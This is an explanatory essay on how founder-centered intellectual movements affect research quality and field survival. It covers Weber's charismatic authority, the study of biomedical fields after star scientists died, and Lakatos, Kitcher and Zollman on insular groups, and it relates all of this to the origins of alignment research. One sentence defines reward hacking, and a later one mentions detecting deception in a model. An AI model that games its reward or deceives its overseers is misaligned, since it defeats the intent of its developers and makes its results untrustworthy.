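# How founder-centered intellectual movements shape research quality and field survival

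## What is a founder-centered movement, and how can its success be judged?

A founder-centered movement is a group that shares a program of ideas and treats one founder's work and judgment as the main authority. Psychoanalysis in Sigmund Freud's lifetime is the best-known example, and there are others in psychology, philosophy, religion and on the edges of engineering. Many also teach a self-improvement doctrine, which promises members better thinking, health or character through a method they can learn.

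Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, grew partly out of the rationalist community. This founder-centered movement formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays and the forum LessWrong, with the aim of better reasoning. What happened to earlier movements that had a founder and a doctrine of better thinking?

Two papers count the Rationalist movement among the origins of AI safety, the wider field to which alignment belongs, but neither treats it as the only one. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who both saw a superintelligent machine as a threat to human existence. It also gives a large role to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that turned this worry into five technical problems, including reward hacking, where a system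 earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique of how the field treats anti-Blackness, gives a more hostile account. It takes up an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who list Rationalism among seven overlapping ideologies behind AI safety.

### Charisma and what replaces it

Most discussion of founders and followers still relies on the sociologist Max Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), which distinguishes three reasons people accept commands as legitimate. Some obey rules, and obey officials only as far as the rules empower them. Others obey out of respect for custom. Still others obey a particular person because they believe that person has exceptional gifts. Weber called this last kind charismatic authority.

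By this definition, a leader's gifts need not be real, as long as followers believe in them. Weber classed Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, with revered prophets and war heroes, while allowing that Smith might have been a deliberate swindler. A founder can therefore hold charismatic authority whether or not his ideas are good.

In Weber's pure case of charismatic authority, the leader's followers have no appointments, careers or salaries. The leader calls people to the work and steps in when they fall short. He must keep proving himself, and he will probably lose his hold if his efforts fail for long enough, above all if he stops benefiting his followers. Weber had miracles and battles in mind. In an intellectual movement, the proof might be a cured patient, a successful prediction, or a member's feeling of thinking more clearly than before. Members can easily supply that feeling themselves,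 so it can keep a founder's standing high through a long run of failures that outsiders would notice.

Weber thought charisma could not last in its pure form. He wrote that it exists only "in the process of originating." The followers want the community to continue, and the inner circle wants families, incomes and secure positions. When the leader dies, somebody has to decide who speaks for the movement. Weber used the term routinization for the transfer of personal authority to offices, rules and institutions, and gave an example from church history. Christians at first believed that only martyrs and ascetics, whose holiness was evident to everyone around them, could absolve mortal sins. Over time this power moved to the office of bishop or priest. A believer could then receive absolution from an unimpressive man, because the power now came from ordination rather than personal holiness.

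While the founder of an intellectual movement is alive, the founder may decide who understands the doctrine. Afterwards, a training institute may examine and certify people instead. Weber expected this change, noting that followers set up norms for recruitment that involve training or tests of eligibility.

Weber also thought that charisma can turn into tradition, rational rules, or a mixture of the two, and which one it becomes matters a great deal for research. A movement that settles into tradition treats the founder's texts as a canon for later members to interpret. One that settles into rules may adopt procedures such as experiments, statistics and outside referees, which can contradict the founder. Weber was writing about states and churches, so applying his scheme to research is an inference, and the scheme is disputed even for religious movements. *Unrecognized charisma?*, a study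 of four religious leaders including L. Ron Hubbard of Scientology, concluded that the organizations they left behind differ significantly from Weber's model. This would probably have troubled Weber less than it might seem, because he said that his pure types seldom occur in history and are useful as sharp concepts that historians can compare with messy cases.

### When intellectual movements arise and succeed

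Weber's subject is what holds a group together from within. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005), by the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross, is the standard reference on how such a group fares in universities and journals. It defines a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research program, or a "project for thought," against resistance from others in the scientific or intellectual community. A popular line of research that meets no resistance therefore does not qualify. These movements are political in the modest sense that they seek to change who gets a field's jobs, money and attention. They are also temporary, but a movement's disappearance does not prove that it failed, since it may have succeeded and become an ordinary part of its field.

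Frickel and Gross put forward four propositions:

1. A movement is more likely to emerge when people of high status in a field have complaints against its central tendencies. Their grievance makes them ready to organize.
2. It is more likely to succeed when conditions give it access to key resources, such as jobs, funding, organizations and prestige.
3. Its chances improve with its access to places where members can have sustained contact with possible recruits. Laboratories, conferences, research retreats and academic departments all serve.
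4. Success depends on how well members frame their ideas to fit the concerns that people in the field already have.

Frickel and Gross based their propositions on a varied set of cases, including failures, which is better than studying only successful movements, but they did not test the propositions on a full set of movements. The philosophical essay *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* objects to the phrase "general theory" in their title, arguing that the article offers some generalizations about helpful conditions but too little about how particular institutions and networks operated in particular cases.

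In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organization, published *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, in which its director, Luke Muehlhauser, interviewed Frickel about the theory. Muehlhauser presented the propositions as promising but "merely a starting point," and nothing in Frickel's replies contradicted this. Frickel said the article was deliberately broad so that others could build on it, and that as a recipe for changing a field it was "still under development." He named academics who want to redirect research in their own field as its most obvious users. He also doubted that case studies alone could take the theory much further, because a case study describes one instance in detail and by design does not produce general knowledge. He wanted comparisons across disciplines and countries, and studies of how movements come and go over decades,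 but he had not yet found a systematic way to identify the movements to count.

One of Frickel's answers shows that the theory explains how movements win followers, prestige and stable institutions, but can't be used to judge whether what they teach is true or useful. He called the belief that the best new ideas drive science largely mistaken. Ideas win, he said, when their champions build the networks and alliances needed to topple an orthodoxy. His example was the debate over climate change in the United States, where deniers of the science organized first and blocked policy for years. By the theory's standard that was a success, though Frickel called it a tragic one.

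### Three kinds of success

Sociologists who study protest movements also find success hard to judge. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* notes that a movement's goals may be as vague as "saving the environment," and that its factions may not agree on them. *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond* describes outcomes ranging from changes in participants' own lives, through changes inside the organization, to changes in the wider society. For movements of ideas, it helps to distinguish organizational survival, the spread of ideas, and lasting contribution, because people often offer evidence of one as if it were evidence of another.

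Organizational survival is the continued existence of a movement's institutions, whether or not they produce research. Its measures are membership, budgets, staff and buildings. These figures are fairly easy to find, but movements have reasons to count generously, and a person who once took a course may be listed as a member for life. *When Prophets Die*, edited by Timothy Miller, followed eleven new religions past the deaths of their leaders and found that many survive and some prosper, contrary to the common belief that a movement falls apart when its leader dies. In the book's introduction, quoted in the review *The Survival of New Religious Movements*, J. Gordon Melton argues that new religions that fail mostly do so in their first decade. He attributes these failures to an unresponsive public and a founder who cannot organize. The book's eleven groups were prominent enough to attract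 scholars, so they probably overstate the typical chance of survival. Even so, outliving its founder is fairly ordinary for a movement that has already lasted ten years, which makes survival a weaker sign of health than it looks.

The spread of a movement's ideas is how many people have taken them up, which scholars usually measure by counting citations. A high total can mislead because critics cite work they attack, and members may cite mostly one another. The latter is a sign of insularity, the degree to which members read, cite, train and certify mostly one another. A useful count therefore separates citations from inside and outside the movement and considers why outsiders cite it. Even then, it misses ideas that spread through bestsellers and everyday speech, as much of Freud's vocabulary did.

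Lasting contribution means findings, methods or concepts that people outside the movement still use. It is the hardest of the three to measure and the most important for judging research. If the movement offers a treatment, the best evidence is a controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign patients to the treatment or a comparison group and compare how they do. A randomly assigned comparison group is needed because people who seek out a therapy differ from those who do not, and many would have recovered anyway. An outside test is one whose result the movement's members do not control, and a favorable result from skeptical researchers is stronger evidence than several from the founder's clinic.

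When a movement offers no treatment to test, its success can be judged by whether outsiders use its work, for example whether other laboratories repeat its experiments or engineers build with its methods. Outsiders sometimes adopt things that do not work, so use is most convincing when the work has also been tested. Use can also be hard to trace. A successful technique tends to lose its founder's name as it enters the textbooks, so a movement's contribution may be at its largest when its citations have begun to fall.

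Alignment research will be hard to score on this measure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes it as a problem of "evidence of absence" because researchers must justify, to very high confidence, that no unacceptable failure will occur. No trial can settle that the way one can settle whether a therapy relieves depression. Outsiders can still test the field's narrower products, such as a training method or a way of detecting deception in a model.

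### Eight movements

Eight movements have a single dominant founder, a program that established experts resisted, and enough of a written record to compare. Each is dated by its founding book where there is an obvious one.

| Movement | Founder | Date | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychoanalysis | Sigmund Freud, neurologist | 1890s | Relief from neurosis by making unconscious conflicts conscious |
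| General semantics | Alfred Korzybski, engineer | 1933 | Saner thinking through attention to the gap between words and things |
| Dianetics | L. Ron Hubbard, fiction writer | 1950 | A mind cleared of the effects of painful memories |
| Objectivism | Ayn Rand, novelist | 1957 | A life guided by reason and rational self-interest |
| Behavior analysis | B. F. Skinner, psychologist | 1938 | Better conduct and teaching through control of the consequences of behavior |
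| Cognitive therapy | Aaron Beck, psychiatrist | 1960s | Relief from depression by testing one's own distorted thoughts |
| Cryonics | Robert Ettinger, physics teacher | 1964 | A chance of revival for people frozen after death |
| Molecular nanotechnology | K. Eric Drexler, engineer | 1986 | Machines that build almost anything atom by atom |

Some rows fit less well than others. Cryonics offers its members longer life and molecular nanotechnology offers the world a technology, but neither teaches a method of better thinking. Both belong here because they resemble the early alignment field, a comparison already made by Muehlhauser, who was close to that field. By 2017 he was working for the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), which funds research on risks from advanced AI. His *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) includes both among its cases of how young fields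 grew. He says he picked cases mostly for their resemblance to the AI-risk field as it stood in mid-2016 and for the availability of good historical sources.

Behavior analysis and cognitive therapy are in the table for nearly the opposite reason. Each had a founder with great authority and a promise of better living, and each left methods that clinicians with no loyalty to the founder still use. Including only notorious groups would have predetermined the answer. But because the cases were chosen with their outcomes already known, the share of successes among the eight does not show how often such movements succeed, and eight cases are too few for statistics anyway.

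Another problem is that these histories cover movements people remember, so choosing better examples from them would not help. Historians don't write about a founder with forty readers and a newsletter that stopped after three years. *The Patterns, Sources, and Implications of Rapid Church Growth* (2019), a study of Seventh-day Adventism, guesses that hundreds of new religious groups form around the world each year and says that most come to nothing. There is no similar estimate for schools of thought, but they probably don't do much better.

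An influential book by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found, from 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, that nonviolent resistance reaches its goals more often than violent resistance. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) examines whether missing cases could change this result, since a violent uprising makes the news even when it fails, while a failed peaceful campaign may leave little record. Dworschak simulated the missing failures and found that adding, on average, a single one could overturn the main result. This is partly because the result was already fragile. In the book's two fullest statistical models, which use 134 campaigns, the advantage of nonviolence was weakly significant in one and not significant in the other.

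The same gap could mislead anyone comparing founders. Suppose that deference to a founder ruins most movements within a few years because nobody corrects the founder's early mistakes. If the ruined movements are forgotten and the survivors had unusually able or lucky founders, deference will look harmless. Failures can also be overrepresented. Lurid ones get books written about them, while a movement that quietly became a normal branch of science may no longer be remembered as a movement. The study of new religions had this problem. According to *The Basis of Mormon Success*, almost all the early case studies were of groups that had failed or soon would, which left scholars with little to say about why a few succeed.

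In principle, the remedy is to start from attempts to build movements, including those that failed. *Movement Emergence and Success*, on local opposition to risky building projects, recommends comparing communities that might have mobilized, whether or not they did, because sustained movements are rare and almost certainly atypical. The researchers could identify these communities through federal environmental requirements. No similar requirement applies to founding a school of thought, so attempts are harder to identify.

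## Does a dominant founder slow a field down?

Nobody keeps a register of failed schools of thought, but biologists' publications are well recorded, and the dates when leading biologists died are easy to find. A researcher can therefore compare topics that lost their most eminent figure with similar topics that did not. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) makes this comparison across three decades of mostly American medical research.

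The project grew out of a bet between two of its economists, Pierre Azoulay and Joshua Graff Zivin, after they left a talk by a renowned scientist in 2003. Azoulay supposed that the man's brilliance must improve the work of everyone around him, while Graff Zivin guessed that he might "suck all the oxygen out of the room." They later wrote that both seemed to have been right.

Azoulay and colleagues took their title from the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Studies have not supported the idea that older scientists are more resistant to new theories. Fischer, in *Max Planck on innovation and age*, cites a study of 78 scientists writing between 1859 and 1869, whose age made no difference to whether they accepted evolution, and another in which older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. Azoulay and colleagues instead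 tested whether people who might have joined a topic stay away while its star scientist is alive.

### 452 deaths

They identified 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5 percent of the relevant workforce, by their large grants, heavy citation, patents, academy membership or early prizes. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants, at a median age of 61. Some 185 died suddenly and 229 after a long illness.

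The economists then had to define each star's field without relying on who cited or worked with whom. They used the "related articles" function of PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, which compares titles, abstracts and subject keywords. They took every paper on which the star was last author in the five years before death, since in the life sciences that position marks the head of the laboratory. Each paper and its related articles counted as one subfield. Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died in 2003, had 12 such papers and therefore 12 subfields. One of the papers, on how yeast forms spores, had 72 related articles. The 452 stars yielded 3,076 subfields, and the typical one held about 60 articles when the star died. A "field" in this study is therefore closer to a research question than to a discipline.

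The comparison papers came from the same journal and year, and the last author of each was a star who went on living. They had similar numbers of authors and citations, and their stars were about the same age. Herskowitz's spore paper was matched with ten such papers, including one on the hepatitis C virus. The matching produced 31,142 comparison subfields, and publication in the two groups followed similar trends up to the death.

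The estimate rests on an equation of this form:

expected papers = exp(β₀ + β₁·After + β₂·After·Lost + age + year + subfield)

"After" equals 1 from the date of the star's death, in both the star's subfield and its comparison subfields. "Lost" equals 1 only in subfields whose star died. The last three terms account for the usual rise and decline of a topic, the growth of science over time, and fixed differences between subfields, so β₂ is the extra change that follows a death. For papers by people who had never written with the star, β₂ was 0.082. Because the equation is exponential, that is e^0.082 − 1, or 8.6 percent more papers. The 2015 working paper gave the same figure.

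Papers by the star's former coauthors fell by 20.7 percent, not counting the star's own papers. Total output rose by 5.2 percent, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish confidently from zero. (The American Economic Association's *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019), a summary for general readers, gives around 7 percent.) Estimated total output rose despite the coauthors' decline because they had written only about 11 percent of the papers in these subfields, so a modest rise among everyone else added more papers than the coauthors' large fall removed.

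The increase was concentrated in the most cited work. Among papers by non-collaborators, the number in the bottom quarter of all biomedical papers by citations did not increase. The number between the 75th and 95th percentiles rose by 13 percent, between the 95th and 99th by 26 percent, and in the top 1 percent by 38 percent. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but larger increases among more highly cited papers are hard to explain as opportunists publishing weak work.

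Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, though many were experienced scientists. They took up its central questions but drew on different literature, and the increase was confined to papers that cited nothing from the subfield's earlier work. Even so, they rarely overturned what the field believed. Azoulay and colleagues found that the newcomers were not publishing more overall. They had moved from other topics, so the deaths changed where good work happened without clearly adding to the total.

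### Why outsiders stayed away

Azoulay and colleagues largely ruled out the possibility that stars block rivals through journals and grant panels. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars edited a journal, and only three sat on a review panel of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of this research.

They then divided the subfields by features of the star, the topic and the star's coauthors, and measured the rise in outsiders' papers in each group. The table gives the results as percentages. The last six rows cover only subfields whose stars had above-median citations, because outsiders hardly entered the others.

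| Feature of the subfield | Change where low | Change where high |
|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | +4% | +13% |
| Star's grant money | +1% | +18% |
| How closely its papers resemble one another | +22% | +7% |
| How much its papers cite one another | +17% | +10% |
| How much its authors write with the same people | +14% | +7% |
| Editorials written by the star's coauthors | +16% | +9% |
| Coauthors on NIH review panels | +14% | −8% |
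| Coauthors' share of the subfield's grants | +19% | +9% |

The first two rows support what Azoulay and colleagues call Goliath's shadow. Outsiders see that a topic has a dominant figure, decide that a challenge is not worth the trouble, and work on something else, even if nobody turns them away.

The remaining rows cover what happens after the star's death. Outsiders entered less where the topic was tight and self-referential, and where the star's old coauthors had influence over funding and journals. This evidence is weaker, because the differences between tight and loose topics are not statistically significant, and the economists say these comparisons show correlations, since a death cannot be treated as random within such groups. Still, every row shows the same pattern. A star's network of loyal collaborators can apparently keep a topic closed to outsiders after the star dies.

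In the working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long." They left that line out of the published abstract and declined to draw policy conclusions in the article. One of the article's checks found that most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, while the deaths of older stars made little difference. This fits poorly with the idea that stars stay too long, though perhaps the older ones had already stopped overshadowing anyone. The stars had earned their position with good work, and the economists think the stars' net contribution was probably positive. They add that a leader's control might help a field early on, but their data cannot test this.

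### Work since 2019

Azoulay and colleagues have put their replication data online, but nobody seems to have repeated the test of outsiders' entry with a different set of stars or in another science. Later researchers have mostly used the method or the data for related questions.

The nearest study in another discipline, *Don't follow the leader* (2023), covers more than 250,000 abstracts from American Physical Society journals. It defines superstars as the top 0.1 percent of physicists by h-index, which combines how much a person publishes with how often others cite that work. Physicists who collaborated with superstars published more and gathered more citations. When the joint papers were excluded, their records were no better than other physicists' and sometimes worse. Physicists who produced novel work early on without a superstar's help kept producing it, and published more than the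 superstars' early collaborators. This is consistent with followers gaining less from a leading figure than they appear to. But the study had no deaths to use as natural experiments, so the differences may arise because superstars attract a different kind of young physicist.

*Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) follows the subfields that lost a star scientist to 2019 and links collapse to ideas that had not spread far. Among inventors, *Knowledge Transmission Across Ages* (2024) found that surviving colleagues' patenting fell less after the death of a collaborator aged 45 to 59 than after the death of one aged 30 to 44, possibly because older colleagues know less about recent ideas. Bocconi University's *The Innovation Shock* summarizes research in which firms could cushion the loss of an inventor on their own staff but had much more trouble replacing partners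 in other organizations.

None of this overturns the 2019 result, and the method is still well regarded. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) uses ordinary publication records, but describes designs like the star-death study as "considerably more decisive" on questions its own data leave open.

### Revolutionaries who stay

The stars in the 2019 study were eminent within an established science, while the founder of a movement usually claims to have started something new. In *The Constraining Influence of the Revolutionary on the Growth of the Field*, Young and Weimer (2021) make a bolder argument about such founders. They argue that a person who transforms a field often later stops its progress, which resumes only when that person leaves or dies.

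Young and Weimer's explanation is mainly psychological. To overturn an orthodoxy, a thinker must discount opponents for years, even those with good arguments. Success reinforces the habit, and the thinker then discounts the next generation too. Followers hold back out of loyalty, gratitude or fear, which Young and Weimer present as an extension of Weber's charismatic authority. Even rebels have to argue in the founder's terms. The two also give three examples besides Sigmund Freud, whose secret Committee of loyalists guarded his central doctrines.

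Charles Darwin had no workable account of heredity. He assumed that offspring blend their parents' traits, and in 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out that blending would dilute any useful new trait until it disappeared. Darwin privately conceded the point. Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas could have solved the problem, because they showed that traits are inherited as separate units. Young and Weimer say that biologists ignored Mendel for decades because Darwin never endorsed him, and that the X-club, a dining society of nine allies, protected Darwin's theory from revision.

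The dates are a problem for this account. Darwin died in 1882, and biologists rediscovered Mendel only in 1900. If Darwin's presence had been holding genetics back, his death should have helped sooner. Young and Weimer also report that rival theories came close to replacing Darwin's between 1890 and 1910, so the field was hardly stagnant. They also say that Darwin found mathematics repugnant and nearly reached Mendel's ratio in his own experiments without seeing why it mattered, so he seems to have missed the idea rather than suppressed it.

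Ronald Fisher, who shaped statistics from about 1915 to 1955, fits better. He popularized the significance test, in which a researcher assumes that there is no real effect and rejects that assumption if the data would then be improbable. When Jerzy Neyman, who was building a rival theory of testing with Egon Pearson, refused to teach only Fisher's views, Fisher told him "from now on I shall oppose you in all my capacities." Fisher also edited a journal, the *Annals of Eugenics*, so he had the direct control that Azoulay and colleagues hardly ever found. Yet Neyman and Pearson still published, and Young and Weimer admit that statistics advanced through them. The damage Young and Weimer describe was in psychology and sociology, where students learned significance testing as if it were the only method of science, long after Fisher could no longer defend it. Most psychologists, unlike statisticians,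 could not judge Fisher's claims and argue back.

Noam Chomsky's absence from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is the closest case to an experiment. His *Syntactic Structures* (1957) persuaded many linguists that they could study grammar independently of meaning. In 1966 he left MIT for two years at Berkeley. According to an account that Young and Weimer quote, his students' proposals then became "more daring, more original," and grew into a rival program called generative semantics, which put meaning first. When he returned, he defended the older view from MIT, which had trained 48 publishing students, compared with about five for the scattered rebels. But one absence proves little, since daring proposals may be wrong. The rebellion also continued after his return, and a 1971 survey of the dispute placed him in the minority.

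Young and Weimer call their article an overview meant to make the thesis plausible, and it does only that. They chose four famous people who seemed to show the pattern and had no comparison group. Measuring a delay would require some estimate of how fast linguistics or statistics would have moved otherwise, perhaps from revolutions whose leaders left early. Young and Weimer do say that when a leader abandons a field early, rival programs multiply quickly and few people explore the original one in depth, but they don't compare any such field with the ones they chose. They also count the economist John Maynard Keynes as another example of their pattern and say that his early death fossilized his ideas. If a field stagnates whether its founder stays or dies early, it is hard to see what would count against the thesis.

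Young and Weimer's account of who renews a field also differs from the biology data. They say Freud's death freed his followers to develop ideas they had suppressed. In the 452 biology cases, followers published less after such a death, and outsiders produced the new work.

### Movements outside the university

The deterrent effect probably carries over to movements. A capable outsider who sees a group organized around one admired person has good reason to work elsewhere, even if nobody in the group is hostile. The founder may then sincerely believe that critics have nothing to say, because the people most likely to criticize the work never joined. Old collaborators also seem to matter, since a founder's death may change little if they control the money, the journal and the training.

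Agreement within such a group is poor evidence that its members are right. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues that researchers who share assumptions, methods and data will confirm one another's findings more often and so feel more certain. Biologists are open to this too, but researchers on neighboring topics usually read the same literature.

The renewal that follows a star's death probably does not carry over to founder-centered movements. The newcomers in Azoulay's data came from other laboratories that used similar methods, applied to the same funding agency and could publish in the same journals, so they could enter a dead star's topic without joining anything. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results even to pure mathematics or particle physics, where people collaborate differently. A movement with its own institute and vocabulary is even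 less like the fields they studied.

The effect of a founder's death on output depends heavily on how much of the work insiders do. In the biological subfields, the star's coauthors wrote about a tenth of the papers. If a movement's insiders wrote nine tenths, and the same percentage changes followed the founder's death, output would fall by about 18 percent instead of rising by 5. This is only an illustration, and it optimistically assumes that outsiders would arrive at the rate they did in biology. General semantics, which faded after Alfred Korzybski died in 1950, had no neighboring laboratories with researchers ready to enter the field.

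## Can isolation from critics ever help research?

Judging by the biology data, a tight circle around one scientist seems to hurt a field because capable outsiders stay away. But a new research program can rarely answer every objection at the start, and if its members gave up whenever a critic had the better argument, they would abandon some good ideas too early. Philosophers of science have tried to work out when shielding a program from critics does more good than harm, at first from historical cases and later with mathematical models.

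### Living with unanswered objections

The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientists should give up a theory once observations contradict it. Imre Lakatos, his colleague at the London School of Economics, objected that good scientists often persist anyway and are right to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, one of Lakatos's examples was Copernicus, whose 1543 theory had the earth circling the sun. If the theory was right, the nearest stars should have shifted slightly against the farther ones over the year. Astronomers could not detect this shift until 1838, long after they had accepted that the earth moves.

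Lakatos assessed research programs rather than single theories. He defined a research program as a series of theories that share a hard core of central claims, which members refuse to give up. When a prediction fails, they instead change a protective belt of further assumptions around the core. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), Lakatos imagines a planet that strays from the path Newton's laws predict. A Newtonian proposes that an unseen second planet is pulling on the first, and builds a telescope to find it. If the telescope shows nothing, the Newtonian may propose that a dust cloud hides the planet, and send a satellite to look for the cloud. Each proposal protects the core while making a new claim that somebody can check.

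A program is progressive if its successive theories predict things nobody expected and at least some of those predictions come true. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet last seen in 1682, and it came back in 1758. A program is degenerating if its successive theories predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing and members adjust their assumptions to fit the facts. Lakatos thought Marxism had become a degenerating program. It predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialized society, and when it happened in Russia, Marxists explained the failure afterwards.

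Lakatos asked research programs for only intermittent success, which he said left room for "dogmatic adherence" within the bounds of reason. His best case is William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Prout knew of many exceptions and blamed impure samples. His followers spent decades improving purification methods, but in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that the idea had no foundation. In the twentieth century, Ernest Rutherford's school found that an element can have forms that react identically but differ in weight, so a fractional weight may be the average of a mixture. Prout's followers had kept a good idea alive, but the solution came from a different research program.

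Nobody can apply Lakatos's criterion with confidence while a research program is still under way. In 1974 his student Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ scores were a degenerating program. In 1987 James Flynn reported large rises in scores from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain. A founder whose predictions have failed can therefore always ask for more time. The criterion is still useful for judging how a movement defends itself. Describing critics' motives or defects instead of answering their criticism can never make a program progressive, because it predicts nothing new about the subject.

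### Keeping some people on the long shot

Lakatos defended a program that its members believe in, while Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how a whole community should divide its researchers among rival ideas. He imagined that in 1787 the evidence stood at 51 to 49 in favor of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released, and that one experiment by Antoine Lavoisier reversed the numbers. If all chemists were rational in the usual sense, they would all switch theories at once. Kitcher thought the community would do better to keep some people on each theory, because the evidence was so close.

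He therefore saw value in people who held on to a theory too long. Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston after it had stopped being reasonable to do so, which gave the theory every remaining chance to succeed. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift, which later proved right.

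Kitcher's simplest model concerns a molecule whose structure every chemist wants to know. Method I is more promising than method II, so each chemist, reasoning alone, picks method I. But each added worker helps less than the one before. Kitcher writes the chance that a method succeeds with n workers as p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance with unlimited labor and k measures how quickly it responds to more workers. He assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. With N chemists, the best number to put on method I is

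n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.1, and methods I and II would succeed 60 and 30 percent of the time, respectively, with unlimited labor. The formula assigns about 53 chemists to method I and 47 to method II. The community then has about an 89 percent chance of finding the structure, compared with 60 percent if everyone uses method I.

Ambition can produce nearly the same split. If the discoverer wins a prize, a chemist on the crowded method has many rivals and may gain by switching. With these numbers, the competition settles at about 68 chemists to 32, and the chance of success is still about 89 percent. Ambition can fail to produce a good split when a method needs a critical mass, because one chemist switching alone cannot make it worth trying. In that case, Kitcher says, it helps to have laboratory directors whose students switch with them. A founder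 with loyal followers might help a field in the same way, by keeping enough people on a neglected idea to test it fairly.

This is a strong argument for tolerating an insular group, but Kitcher's model assumes that everybody can tell whether an answer is correct once a method delivers it, and many movements don't meet that condition. Chemists can check a proposed structure, but a member's sense of thinking more clearly doesn't show that a movement's methods work. The argument also gives people a reason to work on an unlikely idea, but no evidence that the idea is true. Kitcher's mathematical results may be fragile too. According to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a research summary by one of his critics, slightly weakening two key assumptions makes models like his behave quite differently.

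### Bad luck in a well-connected group

Kitcher's chemists need ambition or loyalty to stay on different paths. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, showed that researchers can also stay on different paths because they have not heard one another's results. He used a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, which works as follows:

1. Each researcher chooses between an old method, whose success rate everybody knows, and a new one that may be better or worse.
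2. Each has a belief between 0 and 1, the probability that the new method is better. Those above one half use the new method, and the rest use the old one.
3. Those who use the new method get results that bear on how good it is. Using the old one reveals nothing about the new.
4. Everyone sees their own results and their neighbors' results, and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.
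5. The process repeats until everyone is nearly certain that the new method is better, or until everyone has gone back to the old one. In the second case no further evidence can arrive, so the group never recovers.

In Zollman's example, four medical researchers consider a new treatment that is in fact better. A trial of it goes well 60 percent of the time if the treatment is better and 40 percent if it is worse. Only C and D believe in it enough to try it, and both get bad results, which happens 16 percent of the time. Each bad result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. D starts with a belief of 0.66, or odds of 1.94 to 1, and the two bad results reduce the odds to 0.86 to 1, a belief of 0.46.

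| Researcher | Belief at the start | After one round, all four sharing results | After one round, in a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

When all four share their results, every belief falls below one half, nobody tries the new treatment again, and the group loses it for good. Now suppose they sit in a ring in the order A, C, B, D, and each hears only from their two neighbors. D's neighbors, A and B, used the old treatment, so D knows of only one bad result and tries the new treatment again. If D then gets three good results, B's belief rises from 0.30 to 0.59, B starts testing too, and B's results reach C. But D's next trial has a 40 percent chance of going badly, in which case D's belief drops to 0.46 and nobody is left testing.

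Zollman ran 10,000 simulations of small groups for each setting. Groups linked in a ring, where each member is connected to two neighbors, found the better method most often. Fully connected groups found it least often but were much faster. The wheel, a ring with one member linked to everyone, fell in between. That central member resembles a founder whose results everyone else reads, but Zollman attributed the wheel's extra errors to the number of links rather than to the inequality. Among all possible networks of up to six people, those with fewer links did better, and how unevenly the links were spread made no difference.

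People in these simulations share data, but the center matters more when people share opinions. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes an earlier model in which people tend to voice the views of those around them, and their stated opinions carry especially little information when everyone is linked to one central person. Similarly, Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of the field, cites two laboratory experiments in which group estimates leaned toward the first guesses of the best-connected people. So a founder at the center of a movement probably does less harm if members share results than if they share opinions.

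### How far the effect reaches

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) named the advantage of sparse groups the Zollman effect and found that it appears only when the two methods are nearly equal, the group is small and each round produces little data. Otherwise, misleading runs of results are too rare to fool the group, and cutting communication only slows it down.

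Zollman's simulations compared two methods with success rates of 50 and 50.1 percent. Rosenstock and colleagues kept his ten researchers and 1,000 trials per round but raised the better method's rate. At 51 percent, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group was under two percentage points, and at 52.5 percent it disappeared. They also tried 100 researchers at Zollman's original rates. The ring always found the better method, while the fully connected group found it 99.12 percent of the time, but the ring needed 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

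Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that sharing less data is an odd remedy for having too little of it. They suggest that a group should instead require more evidence before dropping a theory, or include stubborn members who keep testing the less promising one, so that everyone can still read everything. This is a serious objection to insularity in young movements, which often do have few members and study small effects that are hard to measure. They may need people who won't give up easily, but they can tolerate stubborn members without ceasing to read outsiders.

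### Factions that form through distrust

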